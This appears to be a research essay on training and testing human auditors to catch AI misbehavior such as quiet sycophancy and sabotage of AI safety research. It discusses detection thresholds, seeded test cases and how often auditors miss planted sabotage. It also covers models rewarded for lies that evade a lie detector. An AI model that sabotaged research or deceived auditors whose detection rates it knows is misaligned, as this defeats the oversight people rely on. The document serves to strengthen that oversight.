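Auditors would be slow to learn what misbehavior looks like if they practised at the prevalence they will find at work. If 2% of transcripts contain misbehavior, there is a 62% chance that a session of 24 transcripts contains none. An auditor would need to read 500 transcripts to see ten cases, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each.

Practice with feedback could be more useful for setting auditors' threshold for flagging misbehavior once they have learned to recognise it. In the blood-cell study, some novices first judged cells with feedback, ending with a block in which abnormal cells were rare. When they then judged a half-abnormal set without feedback, their criterion averaged 0.89, meaning they were reluctant to call cells abnormal. Novices who began without feedback averaged 0.04, which is almost neutral. The reluctant group's criterion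 did not relax during the half-abnormal block, even though abnormal cells had become common again.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also summarise earlier work by Wolfe on how one block of practice affects the next. After a block with feedback, people were less willing to report a target if the block had contained few targets, and more willing if it had contained many. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect. A trainer could therefore use a short practice session with feedback to make auditors more or less willing to flag a case, as needed.

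The last of the four planned sessions may do little to teach auditors where acceptable behavior ends and misbehavior begins, because it withholds feedback until the end. The refresher is better suited to this because it gives feedback after every answer. However, the experiments used hundreds of quick judgments, so 12 transcripts may be too few.

Training with a realistic share of misbehavior mainly reduces false alarms, but it also increases misses. It would make an organisation's auditors worse if they are already too reluctant to flag misbehavior. They should practise with a higher share instead, as long as most of the misbehavior is subtle.

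Auditors should be told that perhaps 2% of the transcripts they read at work will contain misbehavior, even though half of those in class do. Stating the prevalence is easy, and the confession experiment showed that it can change where people set their threshold. If nobody knows the true figure, giving a range is more honest.

### Confidence ratings with feedback

Confidence ratings during training show whether feedback is bringing auditors' confidence closer to their accuracy, as it did in Milička and colleagues' experiment. Some evidence suggests that feedback can also offset general suspicion. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added feedback exercises to inoculation games and found that people became better at telling misinformation from reliable news (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). The benefit for auditors may be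 modest, since feedback alone had a small effect in lie-detection training.

If auditors on the job rate every transcript from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain misbehavior, the organisation can also choose the line itself and change it later without retraining anyone. If they only flag or pass each transcript, the organisation has to accept each auditor's own line. In the opening example, lowering the strict auditor's line from 2 to 1.4 would raise the share of subtle cases caught from 16% to 35%.

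Rating suspicion from 0 to 100 works only if auditors distinguish faint suspicion from none. An auditor who rates everything either 0 or 100 gives no more information than a yes-or-no flag. Auditors also use scales differently, so a 40 from one may indicate as much suspicion as a 70 from another. The organisation would need to check each auditor's ratings against transcripts with known answers before setting a threshold for that auditor.

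### Seeded cases during real work

A seeded case is a transcript with a known answer that the trainer slips in among the real ones. Seeding lets auditors find out when they miss something, which the feedback they get at work does not.

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 real transcripts over several weeks, and the trainer adds 20 subtle cases and 20 near-misses. If the auditor catches 12 of the 20 subtle cases, their estimated hit rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 points. This estimate is too imprecise for judging one auditor, but it can reveal a large problem. With ten auditors who each see different cases, the standard error for the group would fall to about 3.5 points.

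The real transcripts can be used to roughly estimate an auditor's false alarm rate. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all of these transcripts are benign, so the share an auditor flags is only slightly higher than their false alarm rate. The selective auditor flagged 64 of 1,000, so the estimate would be 6.4%, compared with a true rate of 5%. The near-misses show whether the auditor is flagging things that merely resemble misbehavior.

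Seeding changes the prevalence of misbehavior it is meant to measure. If 20 of 1,000 real transcripts contain misbehavior, adding the seeded ones raises the share from 2% to 3.8%. If half of the seeded cases contain misbehavior and auditors get feedback on them, the feedback resembles that from a practice session with the same mix and could make auditors flag transcripts more readily. A trainer who wants to keep their threshold for flagging unchanged may have to include more benign cases or give feedback less often.

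Auditors should know that some transcripts are seeded but not which ones, and the trainer has to withdraw the seeded transcripts before anyone acts on a flag. These transcripts also have to look real, or auditors may learn to spot them and read the rest less carefully.

Most of the evidence for seeding concerns its use in measuring misses. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe mention studies in which researchers inserted positive cases into medical experts' normal workflow. The experts required stronger evidence to call a case positive when disease was rare, even though they received no feedback. These studies show that seeding can reveal misses in real work, but not that it reduces them.

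Trainers can use seeded cases to work out what kind of help an auditor needs. If the auditor catches fewer of them than before and also flags fewer real transcripts, they probably now require stronger evidence before flagging, and a short session with more misbehavior and immediate feedback should help. If they catch fewer seeded cases but flag as many real transcripts as before, they have probably lost some skill, and they need to practise on subtle cases again.

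## Testing whether the skill transfers to real cases

Seeded cases can show that an auditor is losing skill, but not what produced the skill. Auditors may improve after the course because of the briefing, the feedback or simply about five hours of reading transcripts. To find out whether exaggerated examples help, a trainer has to randomly assign people to different kinds of training, then test everyone on subtle cases that none of them has seen.

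An experiment from November 2026 comes closest to this. Its auditors practised on realistic sabotage, with feedback, and did not measurably improve.

### The nearest direct test

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then redid nine of them to reach a false conclusion. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits of the resulting records. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and could use AI assistants and rerun the code. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

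If we randomly pick one audit of a sabotaged record and one of a benign record, the auditor of the sabotaged record is more suspicious only 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few projects the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. If suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. The researcher planted 33 flaws. Auditors encountered them 155 times in total and fully identified the flaw in 27 of those encounters.

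After each audit, the auditor learned whether the record was sabotaged and how. Yet people who had already completed several audits did no better than people on their first. The audits resembled a small amount of training on representative cases, and the result is similar to that of the students who practised only on hard demons and learned nothing. But many auditors did only a few audits, the later ones involved different projects, and the amount of practice wasn't randomly assigned. Each project may also have required different technical knowledge, which exaggerated examples wouldn't supply either.

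A trainer who exaggerates the damage done by sabotage may not make the sabotage easier to see. AI judges rated how much each sabotaged report differed from the honest one, and auditors were hardly more suspicious of the reports that differed more (a correlation of 0.10 across 12 records). However, every report in the study differed a fair amount from the honest version, so the comparison covers a narrow range.

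One person would need 60 hours to read 40 such records at 90 minutes each. A first experiment on exaggerated training should use something quicker to read, such as the short conversations with quiet agreement. Short records can still be hard to judge. On one set of agent transcripts in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, untrained people were right 42% to 44% of the time, depending on whether the count used majority votes or individual answers, while a small AI model was right 58% of the time.

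### Five kinds of training

The experiment needs five groups. Everyone takes the same baseline test before being randomly assigned to one of them. The table uses the strength levels from the shop series, where 1 and 2 count as real strength.

| Group | Written description of the features | Practice transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Faded | Yes | Strengths 4 and 3, then 1 and 2 |
| Exaggerated only | Yes | Strengths 4 and 3 throughout |
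| Representative | Yes | Strengths 1 and 2 throughout |
| Description only | Yes | None |
| No training | No | None |

The three practice groups read the same number of transcripts, on the same topics, with the same benign counterparts, near-misses and feedback. The test has to omit the extra practice that the course gives to people who fail a session, because it would give some groups more reading than others.

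The most important comparison is between the faded and representative groups. They differ only in how strong the misbehavior is during the first half of practice, so a better score for the faded group means that people learn something from exaggerated examples that they don't learn from ordinary practice. Comparing the faded group with the exaggerated-only group shows whether people need to finish on realistic cases. If peak shift matters, the exaggerated-only group should do well on blatant cases and poorly on subtle ones.

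The gap between the representative and description-only groups is the effect of practice and feedback, and the gap between the description-only and no-training groups is the effect of being told what to look for. Any improvement in the no-training group between the baseline and the final test measures the effect of taking a test twice. An organisation with the resources for a sixth group could have it practise on natural transcripts that experts find easy.

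Most studies of detection training lack these comparisons, even those with impressive results. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to distinguish AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones. Everyone improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate control study showed that taking the test twice did not explain the gain, and the researchers replicated the result online.

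MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that the training took less than an hour and directed people's attention to six qualities, including symmetry, memorability and expressiveness. MacLaurin also reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30%. If that means percentage points, people must have started at roughly a third correct, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

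A large gain is easier to achieve when people start below chance. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) explains that people take well-proportioned, familiar faces to be human, when those qualities suggest an AI image. These people already notice a useful cue and only have to reverse the conclusion they draw from it. An auditor who overlooks a missing correction has no such conclusion to reverse. Users who called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair" are a closer parallel, and some auditors may share that habit.

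Southampton's own course, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on it with 661 people, some of whom did an unrelated task instead. The course reliably raised people's accuracy from below chance to above chance. But it combines instructions about which features to use with practice on examples, and the control task included neither, so the experiments can't show which part worked. Likewise, a study that compared exaggerated training only with no training couldn't show which part of the training worked.

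### How far the skill carries

The test should start with cases that closely resemble the training examples and move in steps to cases that differ more, so that a failure shows where the skill stops transferring. The examples in this section assume that auditors were trained on quiet agreement.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transcripts | On a topic absent from the course, a reply at real strength leaves a user's mistake uncorrected |
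| 2 | The model | A model absent from the course writes the same kind of reply |
| 3 | The form of the misbehavior | A model gives up a sound answer because the user objects |
| 4 | The misbehavior itself | An agent deletes customer records without testing the backup |
| 5 | The setting and the origin of the case | A transcript from a documented incident |

Even new transcripts of the same kind can defeat a learner who has merely memorised the old ones. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, rewarded pigeons with food for classifying medical images correctly, then mixed in images the birds had never seen. On the first day of testing, the birds were right this often:

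| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or cancerous tissue on a slide | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium deposits in a mammogram, present or absent | 83% | 69% |
| Benign or cancerous mass in a mammogram | 71% | 50% |

The pigeons had memorised the individual pictures of masses and learned nothing that helped with new ones. Over the next four days they scored 74% on familiar masses and 44% on new ones. Masses were the subtlest of the three tasks, and radiologists find them hard too. A learner may fall back on memorising when the real difference is too faint to find, as it is for an auditor who starts on subtle cases. A test that reused the course's transcripts would not detect this memorising.

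In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), 60 novices trained for four days on pairs of chest X-rays, picking the one with a tumor and then locating the tumor. They performed at chance before training and improved on single X-rays they had never seen. Training on 30 pairs six times transferred about as well as training on 60 pairs three times. But the skill transferred little when the test showed only the tumor, cut out of its surroundings, and much more when the cut-out included some surrounding tissue. The test for auditors should likewise use whole transcripts, because they may recognize a suspicious sentence only when they see it next to the evidence it contradicts.

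Testing on a new model should be a separate level because models misbehave in different styles. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* reports that automatic detectors of sycophancy were less accurate on replies from models they had not been trained on. Human auditors may generalise better, but nobody has checked. The face studies did not test this level either, since both used images from one family of generators, StyleGAN.

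Failure to transfer to a different misbehavior should cause less concern than failure at the other levels, because the benefit of fading was narrow in the experiments by Wisniewski and colleagues. If auditors trained on quiet agreement also improve at finding sabotage, they may only have learned to read more slowly and carefully, which a trainer could teach more easily.

Scores at different levels are not comparable, because one model's transcripts may be harder to judge than another's. The trainer should compare trained and untrained auditors on the same transcripts at each level. If both groups score 20 points lower on the new model, its transcripts are harder and training helps as much as before. If only the trained group's scores fall, the skill has not transferred.

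Documented incidents are too few and too varied to give a reliable score, and auditors may have read about them in the news. The incidents are more useful as a demonstration at the end, with names and recognisable details changed, than as evidence of whether the training works.

### How many people and transcripts

Researchers usually express the size of a training effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among people. (It is a different quantity from d′.) For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

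n = 16 / d²

That gives 64 people per group for a medium difference (d = 0.5) and 25 for a large one (d = 0.8), or 26 after a small correction. Detecting a difference of d = 0.3 would take about 175 per group.

Exaggerated training might well beat no training by a large margin, but it is unlikely to beat representative training by much. It therefore makes sense to put 64 people in each of the two groups that matter most and 26 in each of the others, or 206 in total. Some will drop out before a delayed test. When Roads and colleagues invited their students back after two weeks, 84% came. At that rate, the trainer would need to recruit about 245 people.

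The number of transcripts determines how precisely the test measures each person. With 20 subtle cases, a hit rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, similar to that for the seeded cases. With 80, the standard error is about 6 points. But at three minutes per transcript, 80 subtle cases and 80 benign ones take eight hours to read, so adding people is usually better than giving each person more transcripts.

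Suppose auditors' true d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.42, and the trainer wants to detect an average difference of 0.3. For an auditor who catches half of the subtle cases and flags a fifth of the benign ones, a test with 20 transcripts of each kind adds measurement error of about 0.42. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference is half a standard deviation and detecting it takes 64 people per group. A test four times as long would halve the measurement error, so 40 people per group would be enough. Including 4.8 hours of practice per person, the short test takes about 435 hours for each group of 64, and the long one takes about 510 hours for each group of 40.

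The result of a short test may also hold only for the 20 cases in it. The trainer can reduce this risk without lengthening the test by writing 100 or more subtle cases and giving each auditor a different selection. The analysis should then treat both auditors and cases as samples from larger populations. If baseline scores correlate at 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them gives the same precision with a quarter fewer auditors.

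Short tests also produce some perfect scores, for which d′ has no finite value. An auditor who flags none of 20 benign transcripts has a false alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix adds half a flag to the count and one transcript to the total, which makes the rate 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

Few organisations have 200 auditors. The rest could run the main experiment on people with a similar background and then confirm the result on their own staff, as researchers have done with other professionals. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 analysts served as their own comparison group and made 2,544 judgments, about 80 each. Training raised their accuracy from 72% by 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 15.4. Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real photographs for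 AI images.

An auditing team could adapt this by teaching half of its members to find quiet agreement and the other half to find sabotage, then testing everyone on both. Each half would act as a control for the other. If the courses made everyone generally more careful, though, this design would underestimate their benefits.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

With five groups, five levels of transfer and several measures, at least one comparison is likely to look like a success by chance. The trainer should therefore choose the main outcome before seeing any data. It should be the difference in average d′ between the faded and representative groups on unseen subtle transcripts, measured straight after training.

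The trainer also has to choose the smallest difference worth having. A gain of 0.3 in d′ is a reasonable candidate. For an auditor who flags 5% of benign transcripts, going from 1.0 to 1.3 would raise the share of subtle cases caught from 26% to 37% without any more false alarms. Under the assumptions above, 64 people in each group would estimate the difference to within about 0.21 either way, which allows for these outcomes:

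| Estimated advantage of the faded group | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.56 | Exaggeration helps |
| 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | Undecided, more people needed |
| 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | Any benefit is too small to justify writing exaggerated examples |

If the faded and representative groups both beat the description-only group but neither beats the other, the organisation should train auditors on realistic cases, because exaggerating them takes extra work. If reading the one-page description works as well as five hours of practice, the organisation should give auditors the description instead.

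The main measure has to be whether auditors flag the right transcripts, rather than how often they can name a technique. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it but no better at judging what was true, unless they also received a reminder to think about accuracy. Similarly, one auditor in the sabotage experiment correctly identified the planted flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. The trainer should also record which passage auditors mark, but report those results separately.

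A transfer test can also check what trained people add to software. In the sabotage experiment, the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 separated sabotaged from benign records 73% of the time, against 59% for people, though the gap could be due to chance. But people fully identified one planted flaw that none of the nine AI models recognised even in part. At Southampton, computer models that used the same cues as the trainees reached 94% accuracy on faces. Training that improves auditors only on cases an AI reviewer already catches does little for an organisation that uses both, so the trainer should also report auditors' scores on the cases the AI misses.

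### Weeks later, and when misbehavior is rare

A study of mammogram training shows that a skill can fade within days. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 novices went through nine training sessions of 720 mammograms each, with feedback. The researchers then tested them on new images of obvious cancers, subtle cancers, and breasts with no visible lesion in women who had cancer in the other breast or developed it later.

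| | Before training | After training | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Criterion | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |

The improvement in d′ was too small to distinguish from chance and had disappeared by the last test. The change in criterion was clear and mostly lasted, so the novices ended up more willing to call a mammogram abnormal but no better at telling which ones were. Testing the kinds of cancer separately made sense because people scored higher when there was a lesion to see, but 15 novices were too few to show whether training helped more with one kind than another.

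The effects of DISCERN-AI lasted better. People who took a shortened version still scored above chance on a surprise test 20 days later. For auditors, a surprise test after four weeks would show whether the skill survives between refreshers. The test should use new transcripts and come before any refresher. Alternatively, the trainer could give the refresher to a random half of each group before the test to find out whether the refresher works.

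Auditors should also complete a session in which misbehavior is as rare as it is at work. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged and their auditors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of the flags would be correct. Those rates might change, however, because people adjust how much evidence they require before flagging something when targets become rare, and only a test can show by how much.

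A session of 100 transcripts, two of them misbehaving, would take five hours. Two cases are too few to estimate one auditor's hit rate, but 64 auditors would make 128 judgments of misbehaving transcripts, enough to estimate the group's hit rate to within about 9 percentage points. The right proportion of misbehaving transcripts depends on what auditors actually receive. In Anthropic's blind audit of planted saboteurs, a person read some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior and found the evidence used to identify two of the models. An auditor who works from such a shortlist will see misbehavior more often than one who reads a random sample, so the test should have the same proportion of misbehavior as the shortlist.

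Even a well-run laboratory test can overstate how much training helps at work. Most laboratory studies of anti-phishing training found benefits. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees received a fake phishing email each month, and those who clicked its link saw either an error page (the control group) or one of four kinds of training. On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

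The choice of fake email made far more difference. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation without a control group could have sent the vacation message before the training and the password message after it, then reported a 29-point improvement. A trainer who tests auditors on one set of subtle cases before the course and another set afterwards could make the same mistake, so half of each group should take the two sets in the opposite order.

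Part of the explanation is that people ignored the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter. Auditors on a supervised course can't leave so easily. But the employees also had to take an annual security course, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago.

People who completed the interactive version of the phishing training were 19% less likely to click on phishing links later. Ho and colleagues caution that conscientious people may be more inclined to finish the training. A trainer should therefore include everyone assigned to a group in the results, even those who skip sessions. Otherwise, the effect of people's diligence could be mistaken for an effect of the course.

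The phishing trial needed very large groups because each email yielded only a click or no click. The researchers calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. An auditing organisation can get more information from each person by planting many test cases in their work. It could also train its auditors in batches, in random order, and compare those who have taken the course with those still waiting.

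### Knowing the right answers

Every figure so far depends on the trainer knowing which transcripts contain misbehavior. The known real cases are the ones somebody caught, so a test built from them can overstate an auditor's skill. Suppose a company's agents produce 100 misbehaving transcripts, 40 blatant and 60 subtle, and its investigators catch 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The known cases would then be 36 blatant transcripts and 6 subtle ones. An auditor who spots every blatant case and no subtle ones would score 86% on the known cases but 40% on all 100.

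The sabotage experiment gives an idea of how much such a collection can leave out, because the saboteur listed every planted flaw. Across all the audits, the human auditors failed to identify 16 of the 33 flaws even partially, so a test built from their discoveries would have omitted nearly half of the flaws.

Planted cases solve that problem, but a person or model told to misbehave may do it differently from a model that misbehaves unprompted. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, separates the two kinds of misbehavior. It has 103 transcripts in which models bypassed the rules of a task without prompting, and 1,505 in which prompts or later editing produced more explicit behavior such as direct sabotage. Trainers could teach from planted cases and test auditors on both kinds. If trained auditors do better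 than untrained auditors only on the planted ones, they have learned to recognize features specific to planted cases.

Benign transcripts can be mislabelled too. METR presumes 8,229 runs in the collection to be benign and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. In a test with 100 of these runs, about six would contain misbehavior. If a skilled auditor flags four of the six, those correct flags are scored as false alarms. Such errors lower the best auditors' scores most and make training look less effective. The labels on the 1,014 benign runs reviewed by hand are more reliable, although reviewers can also miss misbehavior.

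A trainer can establish whether some replies are sycophantic without relying on anyone's reading of them. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* asks a model the same neutral question 30 times, such as whether some everyday choice is good or bad. If at least 80% of the answers agree, it treats that answer as the model's own view. It then asks the question in a new conversation, adding only that the user prefers the opposite answer. If the model switches sides, the reply is sycophantic by definition, however reasonable it sounds.

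The method finds sycophancy that nobody planted, without relying on a person to notice it. However, it covers only questions with two defensible sides, and the instructions in that study stopped models from mentioning the user's preference at the start of a reply, which makes the transcripts somewhat artificial. Some of the reversals may also be impossible to detect from the reply alone. Given only the replies, the best detector ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one about 70% of the time on average. Specialists therefore need to check these cases in the same way as those in the baseline test.

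For other misbehavior, an organisation can take a random sample of ordinary transcripts and investigate each one far more thoroughly than auditors normally do, using execution logs and repeated runs. If 2% of transcripts contain misbehavior and each investigation takes half an hour, finding ten cases would take about 250 hours, and the investigators would still miss some. But the organisation could use those ten cases to see what its collection of known cases lacks.

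### Repeating the test as models change

A result from this year's models may not hold for next year's. Earlier courses on AI-generated faces taught people to look for glitches such as a misshapen ear, but a software update can remove those clues, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out. Dawel and colleagues chose broader qualities, hoping these would last longer. When a model leaves a user's error uncorrected, the missing correction should be a more lasting clue than a misshapen ear, because it is the misbehavior itself. A change in the model's style can still make the omission easier or harder to notice.

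The problem is worse if developers train models on the auditors' judgments. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which an automatic lie detector helped to label training data. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, an undetected lie earned 2, and a detected lie earned a negative reward. If that negative reward were −1 and the detector caught a share h of lies, the average reward for lying would be

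2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h

Lying would then earn a higher average reward than honesty whenever the detector caught less than a third of lies. The strict auditor described earlier, who catches 16% of subtle cases, would give lying an average reward of about 1.5. The laxer one, who catches 69%, would make it slightly negative, although that auditor's many false alarms would also punish honest answers. These are only calculated rewards, but the experiments suggest the same pattern. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the same work, reports that models mostly became honest when the detector caught most of the deception, and that otherwise the outcome depended on the training setup.

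If training a model on auditors' flags removes only the sycophancy they notice, they could still catch 60% of the cases in last year's test while missing most of the new model's sycophancy. An organisation that uses auditors' flags in training should therefore build each new test from the latest model's transcripts, keep those transcripts and the judgments of them out of training, and have some auditors whose flags never reach the developers.

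The trainer doesn't need to repeat the full experiment for every new model. Comparing 26 trained auditors with 26 new recruits who haven't yet taken the course would show whether the training still has a large benefit. If it doesn't, the trainer needs to return to the baseline test to find out what auditors now miss.
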